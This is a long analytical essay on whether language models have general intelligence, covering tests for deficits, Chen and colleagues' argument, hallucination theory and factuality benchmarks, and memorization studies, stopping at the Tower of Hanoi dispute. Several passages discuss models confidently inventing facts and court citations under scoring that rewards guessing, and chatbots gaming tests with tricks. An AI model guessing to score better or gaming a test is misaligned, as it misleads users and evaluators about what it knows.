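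Under the repair test, a critic who says that language models as a kind cannot be general must identify a weakness that more training of the usual sort won't remove. In the Leiter Reports discussion, one contributor described an experiment by the economist Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label five body parts. The models drew good possums but placed the labels more or less at random. The contributor blamed a lack of experience of the world. Another, who works on computer vision, thought developers had attached the image components to the language model after training it, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. The disagreement is useful because the two diagnoses lead to different predictions about whether the problem will last.

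It isn't always clear whether a repaired system is still the same kind of system. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, some researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, are pursuing different designs that are meant to learn more from less experience. If developers added a component of this sort to a chatbot and it fixed a longstanding weakness, critics could say they had been right about language models, and defenders could say language models had improved. A successful repair also doesn't show that the earlier model had the ability all along, just as a child's learning to read doesn't show that she could already read.

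Stability concerns the past, and confident criticisms of models have not held up well. In the same discussion, in February 2026, one contributor cited scores of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign of how far models had to go, and seven months later Astra scored 57.2%. Another saw no evidence that models could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any, but in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

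Scores can rise without the ability improving, though, because test questions leak into training data and models memorize the answers. Only new tests of the same ability can show that a weakness is gone. A weakness can also persist because developers haven't prioritized fixing it, as the computer vision specialist suspected was true of image labeling at the leading companies. Persistence is therefore most informative when developers have tried hard to fix the weakness.

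### When the tests disagree

The necessity test comes first because a weakness can be permanent and still irrelevant to general intelligence. A text-only system will never smell smoke, however much text its developers train it on, but few people would think this bears on its intelligence. If general intelligence doesn't require an ability, the other five tests can show only how serious the shortfall is.

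If the parity test finds intelligent people who lack a supposedly necessary ability, most of us would sooner drop the requirement than deny that those people are intelligent. If a requirement passes the parity test, the competence test shows whether a given model falls short of it, and the repair and stability tests show whether that verdict extends to later models.

A model can also have competence without reach. A careful prompt might bring out an ability that the model fails to use in nearly everything people ask of it. The model would be competent under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, but a user would reasonably say that it can't do the job, and it might be judged the same way under a tier scheme that ranks performance.

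All six tests are useless if one treats an ability as all-or-nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, on this assumption, any significant gap between people and models proves that the models lack the ability. It also notes that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum and that people have them to different degrees.

### The argument that language models already qualify

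Chen and his three co-authors, who work in philosophy, data science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego, published the most prominent case for general intelligence in current models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases fix what counts as sufficient. People have it. A pocket calculator doesn't, despite its superhuman arithmetic.
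2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should treat machines the same way.
4. By that standard the evidence for language models is strong, and stronger than the evidence we demand of individual people.
5. The usual objections don't defeat this evidence.
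6. So language models have general intelligence, insofar as individual people do.

The third premise relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. General intelligence, unlike luck, would explain why one system can hold a conversation, write working code and pass exams in unrelated subjects.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. Erika Johnson, who wrote about their argument for the University of California, describes the lowest as the Turing-test level, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical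 reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and the Riemann proof is at least a start on it. In February the four claimed only that language models had reached the first two tiers, and their argument doesn't need the third, since few people would reach it.

They then answer ten objections. The last column of the table gives the test on which each answer mainly relies.

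| Objection to language models | Answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| They only recombine their training text, like parrots | They have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems | Competence |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different | Necessity |
| They understand only words | Language captures a great deal of knowledge about reality | Competence |
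| They have no bodies | We would call an alien who spoke to us by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Necessity, human parity |
| They lack agency | So does the Oracle of Delphi | Necessity |
| They have no sense of self | People have one, but intelligence doesn't require it | Necessity |
| They learn inefficiently | A chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one | Necessity |
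| They hallucinate | People have false memories and biases too, and models are improving | Human parity, stability |
| They bring too little economic benefit | Profit may result from general intelligence but doesn't define it | Necessity |
| Their intelligence is alien | The human mind is only one kind of mind | Necessity |

Seven of the ten answers depend on the necessity test, so a reader who accepts every fact about the models but has a more demanding concept of general intelligence can reject the conclusion. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they call it human-centered to require the ones that involve moving. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition is human-centered too. They have to reply that moving isn't cognitive, and Feser complains that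 they never define "cognitive".

The answer on world models is also open to suspicion because it relies on a modest definition of the term. Critics who think understanding the world takes more than answering hypothetical questions will say that Chen and colleagues have changed the subject.

### Replies to the argument

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that success on benchmarks does not entail generality. They give the example of pigeons that learned in the 1960s to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and could then sort new photographs the same way. Nobody infers from this that pigeons reason flexibly. Tests can also be gamed. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) adds in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that building a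 system to pass a test and then judging it by that test is circular.

Critics are right that good scores don't entail generality, but Chen and colleagues argue that generality is the best explanation of the models' performance. To refute them, a critic has to offer a better explanation. Memorization and gaming would be better explanations of success on familiar tests, but they are much worse explanations of a proof that nobody had found in more than 160 years.

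Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence is more useful where it concerns how models reach their answers. In a 2025 study, models rating the reliability of news sources often agreed with people's verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people held back, while models answered confidently. The difference in method alone proves little. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a robust, general strategy because people don't use it. But misplaced confidence is a fault in the answers themselves, and it bears on the reliability that Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider central to general intelligence. They also list persistent goals and long-horizon reasoning among the essentials that models lack, and the six tests apply to each of these separately.

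The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* against inferring intelligence from a language model's behavior. In his view, we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we can already explain what language models do by their statistical training to predict the next token. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if this mechanism could not fully account for its behavior.

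This standard is too strong. A calculator still adds even though a full account of its circuits explains every answer it gives. Likewise, a complete neuroscience would explain everything people say, but we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Vannacci's account is also incomplete. We can know how developers trained a model without knowing what procedures the training produced, and Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

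Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the Daily Nous comments that behavior alone can't define intelligence, because an enormous look-up table could in principle store a good reply to every possible conversation without being intelligent at all. What we know about a system's inner workings and origins is therefore relevant evidence. That seems correct, and Millière and Rathkopf also deny competence to a model that only looks up memorized sums. But the example counts against language models only if they work like look-up tables. No physical system could store every conversation, so a model that keeps solving new problems must be doing something else. Maudlin thinks models show that an unintelligent system of practical size can produce generally good output, but he assumes that they are unintelligent.

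In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus, also a philosopher, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to whether AI has it is yes in one sense, no in another, and complicated. He also warns that "AGI" brings to mind the robots of science fiction in a way that "general intelligence" does not. If he is right, the necessity test will often give no definite result, and a critic can show at most that a weakness rules models out of general intelligence in one particular sense.

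Feser's reply is the most radical, because it doesn't depend on any weakness in the models. He argues that computer programs respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians can only simulate magic. On his view, mistakes sometimes expose the simulation, and fixing them improves it. He therefore rejects the appeal to the best explanation. Nobody relies on such an inference to conclude that Penn and Teller lack magical powers, he says, because we know what kind of methods they use.

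If Feser is right, language models would not be intelligent even with perfect facts, perfect memory and a body, so the search for a disqualifying deficit is beside the point. His analogy with sleight of hand doesn't settle the question, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, while the two sides dispute whether the right kind of computation could amount to understanding. Feser defends his answer in his book *Immortal Souls*. Commenters on his blog objected that humans also learn language from physical signals alone, so how they get from signals to meaning needs explaining too.

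### Changing the tests after the results

People on both sides of the argument have reason to adjust their standards once they know the results. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) notes that when computers mastered chess, critics reclassified it as brute calculation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that enthusiasts do the opposite, weakening "AGI" until it means high benchmark scores or economically useful work. Sometimes people reconstruct the old standard from memory. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, declares success by the criteria its author would "probably" have given in 2018, such as being able to reason, plan and achieve goals. These criteria are so general that they are easy to satisfy in retrospect.

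Changing the tests for general intelligence can be legitimate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, defending Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's tests of GPT-3, argued that it makes no sense in science to fix one benchmark for a question permanently, since better theories call for better tests. Researchers had thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but Deep Blue, a computer that could do nothing except play chess, showed that it didn't. Learning this about chess was a fair reason to drop it as a test.

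A revised test for intelligence is more credible if the reason for revising it would have been just as good had the machine failed the old one, and if people still pass the new one. Committing to a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their bet, helps even more. Two of Feser's commenters tried to get such a commitment from him. One asked whether any specific behavior requires intelligence, so that computers will never produce it. Defenders of language models who blame every failure on a bad prompt should also have to say which failure they would accept as real.

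## Unreliable factuality

Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each invented a title and gave the wrong year.

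Hallucination differs from ignorance, since a model that answers "I don't know" has stated nothing false. It also differs from lying, because a liar says something other than what they believe, and DeepSeek-V3 apparently had no particular birthday to conceal. Reasoning errors are harder to separate from hallucination. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained the right answer. Researchers often call such mistakes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and contrast them with extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, counted the letters reliably by spelling the word out. But reasoning cannot produce a birthday that a model never learned, so extrinsic errors are the more serious problem for defenders of language models.

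Repeating a question can expose some extrinsic errors but not others. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them. These answers are arbitrary or contradict one another when someone repeats the question, as with Kalai's three birthdays. But a model that picked up a popular myth from its training text may give it as the answer every time.

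### Two versions of the argument

One argument against language models holds that a general intelligence must track the truth, meaning that what it says must depend on how things are. A language model, the argument goes, only produces probable text, and is right when the true sentence happens to be the probable one. The requirement seems reasonable, but models meet it if it only means being right far more often than guessing would allow, across many subjects. Their answers do depend on the facts, through what people have written about them. To exclude models, a critic would have to require near-perfect accuracy, which would exclude people too.

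In the other version of the argument, a general intelligence must know what it does not know. This is the better argument, because it allows for ignorance and some error. Someone who doesn't notice a gap in their knowledge will carry on instead of looking up the answer or asking a colleague. In 2023, Morris and colleagues similarly listed knowing when to ask a human for help among the prerequisites for generality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues found that models judged news sources confidently on thin evidence, which suggests that the models of 2025 were poor at recognizing what they didn't know.

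### Why predicting text leads to false statements

Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well can be expected to hallucinate even if its training data contain no errors. The 2025 paper extends this result, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The theory is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants.

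A base model could avoid errors by reciting its training documents or by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a bad predictor of new text. To show that good predictors make errors, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with classifying them. Divide the plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the sizes of the two sets. Then make a test in which half the items come from real text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is that

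error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts. Pretraining should make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities alone would improve its predictions.

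The proof has two parts. First, suppose the model accepts a particular false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text. If it is calibrated, about 30% of its own output will also be statements it rejects. True statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so nearly all of it must be false.

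The |V|/|E| term is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items seen exactly once. They prove that a base model's hallucination rate on these facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound's correction terms come to about one percentage point for birthdays,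 given a billion training examples and perfect calibration. The bound is nearly tight, because an efficient algorithm has an error rate only slightly above it.

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every hallucination. Authors and publishers mention books and articles in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

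The theory also does not prove that assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-answer database attached to a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ, which the theorem permits. Developers can give up calibration in this sense after pretraining, and they would have to do so to build an assistant that never hallucinated.

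### When abstention pays

Further training reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models counteracts this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer). Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular evaluations Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit.

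Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

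| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and abstain if it is 9. It can only do this if it can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right and the question states the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt.

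They tested the idea on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, they had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, accurate to within about a point.

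| Model | Right, wrong, abstained | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds, but all four models lost accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank them lower for using it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

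In the same experiment, the models abstained more often when the prompt announced a higher penalty, but not nearly often enough. Without the agreement check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### What the factuality tests measure

A factuality score combines how much a model knows with how willing it is to abstain, and the best-known tests combine the two differently.

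SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions on subjects such as politics, sports and music. The questions were chosen because earlier models found them difficult, so scores are not error rates for ordinary use. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google's official score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. F1 penalizes guessing only lightly, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6 when Google introduced the test in 2025, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it had more than about a 28% chance of being right.

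Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a different way of running the test. Epoch, a research group, reports only the share of correct answers, and since August 2026 it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch retested, the instruction cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a cleaner measure of what models know, but they don't show whether a model would abstain when it should.

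*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in fields such as business, health, law and software. It reports a net score and a hallucination rate separately. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one.

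The leading models in autumn 2026 had quite different profiles. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers right. The published figures are enough to calculate the rest of the profile for two of these models, with some rounding error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
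|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon scores higher if the penalty is larger. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

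Sources define "hallucination rate" differently. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate than the 11% above, probably because its figure is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. By Artificial Analysis' definition, a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. But Argon's net score is no higher than Fable's, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

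Both tests measure recall. A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember a birthday, and studies have found that search reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't eliminate them, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and because search doesn't help with mistakes like miscounting letters. A model can also misreport a document it has been given. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test built by Harvey, a legal AI company, checks for this by comparing each piece of work with its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it satisfies every other criterion.

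### Do errors fall as models grow?

Larger models generally know more. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of its test, it suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy might come from the model's size and the computing used to pretrain it. This fits the theory, since a larger network can store more facts. But accuracy can't reach 100% at any size because some questions have no available answer, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes.

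Abstention is less closely tied to model size. In theory, a model that knew nothing about a subject could be perfectly reliable about it by declining every question. On AA-Omniscience, Cohere's Command A+ had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%, although it was not among the leaders in accuracy or net score. When OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

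Still, hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, though not with every release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on about 33% of the questions in PersonQA, its test of facts about people, and o4-mini on about 48%, against 16% for the older o1. Progress over the past year has been clearer. In November 2025 the leader on AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero, meaning it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later the leading score was 54. The improvement is larger than these scores suggest, because the new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports a significant reduction in Astra's hallucinations, although it describes little else outside programming as impressive.

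### How people compare

People also state falsehoods with confidence. Patients with some kinds of brain damage confabulate, meaning that they give detailed false accounts of events without intending to deceive. Healthy people can do something similar when others encourage it. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short accounts of four supposed childhood events. Relatives had supplied three, and the researchers had made up the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven people said they remembered the false event, fully or in part.

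Overconfidence is even more common. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right. When people said they were certain of an answer, they were wrong about a fifth of the time.

These results show that being confidently wrong is compatible with general intelligence. They don't show that people hallucinate as language models do, because Loftus and Pickrell's participants were given a false story that apparently had their own family's backing, and Fischhoff's participants had to choose an answer. SimpleQA includes a question about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Most people would say they had no idea, and very few would make up the years. So a typical adult is better than a model such as Fable 5.1 at noticing that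 they don't know an obscure fact at all.

That does not look like a difference in kind, because language models have some information about whether they have learned something or are making it up. The agreement check worked because models' answers vary more when they lack knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were accurate. Models differ in how much they use this information. Gemini 4 Carbon withholds a full answer on more than a third of the questions and is wrong on about a twentieth, which looks more like the behavior of a cautious person than like DeepSeek-V3 guessing at birthdays.

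### The best reply and the best rejoinder

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives rather than an inherent deficiency of language models. If they are right, developers can fix most of it by changing what they reward. Chen and colleagues add that people are fallible too, so models differ from them only in degree. Together these points make the strongest reply to the argument that factual errors rule language models out of general intelligence.

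The incentives have begun to change. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to non-hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, these weights discourage wild guessing. A model that gets 60% of the questions right, with a hallucination rate of 20%, would gain from another guess only if it were more than about 62% sure. But the two measures are a small part of the index, and most of the rest rewards finished work.

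The incentive explanation calls for caution for two reasons. Most of its proponents worked at OpenAI, which would rather hallucination be a fixable grading problem than a defect in its product. And their experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favor a safeguard, not that the old scoring rules caused the hallucinations. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that stating the incentive isn't enough. Developers would have to train models to respond to it, and possibly to judge better how likely they are to be right.

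The strongest reply is that the rate of error matters less than whether people can tell where the errors are. We learn that a colleague is good with dates and bad with names, and we can hear when they hesitate. A model's false statement may be as fluent and specific as the true ones around it, so a user has to check them all to find it. Such errors have reached court filings. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

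The tally is a poor measure of how often models are wrong, because it also grows when more lawyers use them and when more people look for fake citations. It is better evidence that the errors are hard to spot, although some of these lawyers may not have checked. Agents make the problem worse because they may act on a false statement before anyone reads it.

The rejoinder is partly right. Checking whether two answers agree can warn of some errors, but not those that a model repeats consistently. After this check, Gemini 3 Pro still gave about 9 wrong answers for every 61 right ones, with nothing to mark the wrong ones. But people also make errors without warning. False memories give no warning to the person who has them or to anyone listening, which is why courts don't treat a confident witness as proof. The rejoinder shows a limit on models' usefulness, since we can't yet trust their unchecked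 statements as much as we'd like.

### Applying the six tests

General intelligence doesn't require true answers to every question. It requires only a modest degree of truth-tracking, which current models already have. Some ability to recognize the limits of one's knowledge is much more plausibly necessary, since learning and asking for help both depend on it.

Under the human parity test, general intelligence can't require that a system never be confidently wrong, but it could still require that a system recognize when it doesn't know something about as reliably as an ordinary adult does. Few people would fail this standard, and critics would do better to defend it than to count hallucinations.

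Unreliable factuality affects many tasks, because nearly every kind of work depends on facts. It does less damage where the facts are common knowledge or where the result can be checked, for example by running a program.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can judge their own answers. A single added instruction nearly eliminated abstention in Epoch's tests, so whether a model guesses or declines in one test is weak evidence of what it can do. But when Kalai and colleagues told models the exact penalty for an error, the models were still overconfident. That looks like a real weakness, at least in the models of late 2025.

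The evidence on repair and stability favors the defenders. Asking a model the same question twice requires no new kind of system, and the improvement on AA-Omniscience within a year came from language models. The weakness persists in some of the strongest language models, including Fable 5.1, but Carbon and Argon show that it isn't a fixed property of such models.

Unreliable factuality is therefore a narrow shortfall. A model that could never tell what it knows from what it makes up would have a much more serious deficit, and critics would have good grounds for saying that this rules it out of general intelligence in principle. They could still make that case against language models as a kind if developers trained them for years on tests with stated penalties for wrong answers and the models kept scoring below zero.

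## Altered and compound tasks: do the strengths rest on memorization?

A critic can accept all of a language model's high scores and still deny that they are evidence of general intelligence. The training text includes textbook exercises, exam questions and worked solutions, so a model that does well on a test may be recalling the answers, or using a method that works only on questions in a familiar form. If so, a tier scheme that lets strengths make up for weaknesses would be counting strengths the model doesn't have. This would also undermine Chen and colleagues' argument that general intelligence best explains the scores, since memorization is the obvious rival explanation.

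To find out whether a model is recalling, researchers change the form of a task while keeping the skill the same. The argument then runs:

1. A system with a general skill does about equally well when the form of a task changes but the method doesn't.
2. Language models do much worse when the form changes.
3. So their success on the familiar form came from recall, not from a general skill.

Most of the research concerns the second premise. Some researchers use counterfactual variants, which are familiar tasks with one usual assumption changed. Others use compositional tasks, which chain simple steps, to check whether a model that can do each step can also do the whole. The first premise has had less attention, but the conclusion depends on it just as much.

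### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed an assumption in each of 11 tasks that models did well on. One was two-digit addition, which they moved from base 10 to other bases. In base 9, a carry happens at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 15 is 43. The method is otherwise the one children learn at school.

A model might fail only because it has misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question that depends on the same rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 30 comes after 28). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the check and on the sums themselves, with instructions to think step by step.

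| Base | Understood the rule | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 usually knew how to count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It was more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but less common. We would expect this if the model relied partly on having seen similar sums.

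The chess result is worse for the model. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short openings were legal. Half were, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 88% under the normal rules but only 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, though it could still say where the pieces stood. Its score fell much less, from 99% to 83%, on logic problems rewritten to contradict common sense. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and that a model can do both at once.

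### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied whether models can combine steps they can do separately. They broke long multiplication into a graph of small calculations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying a one, whose results feed into later ones. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples wrote out every step. Training it far longer made no difference.

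Dziri and colleagues found that a problem's partial calculations had appeared significantly more often in the training data when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. They took this as a sign that the model was matching pieces of a problem to pieces it had seen, without learning the general procedure. More strikingly, in four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size the model had not trained on, 82% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, which also suggests memorization.

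Dziri and colleagues also argued that long chains of steps defeat language models in principle. Let ε be the chance that a model goes wrong at a step, and c the most by which it can expect to get back to the right answer after a mistake. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε). If the model never recovers, c is 0 and the limit is 0. With a 1% chance of error per step, such a model would be right about 37% of the time after 100 steps and less than 1% of the time after 500.

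The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a person who makes occasional slips and never checks their work. It shows that language models can't do long compositional tasks only if ε and c can't improve. More training can reduce ε, and a model that checks its work has a higher c. If c were nine times ε, the limit would be 90% however long the chain.

### Reworded school problems

AI developers widely used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a test, so some of its questions had probably leaked into training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's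 number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but two of the models tested subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
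| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers are weak support for this. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argued that the statistical analysis was not rigorous enough. The original score of 87% is an estimate from 100 questions, with a standard error of about 3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that the drops are not statistically significant under the post's assumptions, though they defended their own.

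The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which this objection can't explain. Several models' scores did not recover even when they were shown eight worked versions of the same question. But the failure looks more like a tendency to accept whatever the question includes as relevant than like reliance on memorized answers. A model that subtracts the small kiwis is using every number in the problem, as schoolchildren also tend to do. o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, lost less accuracy than the other three models in the table.

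### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 several of the same researchers at Apple published the best-known version of the argument, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers suspected that ordinary mathematics tests were contaminated. People had done better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but the models had done worse, perhaps because they had seen the older questions. So the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules.

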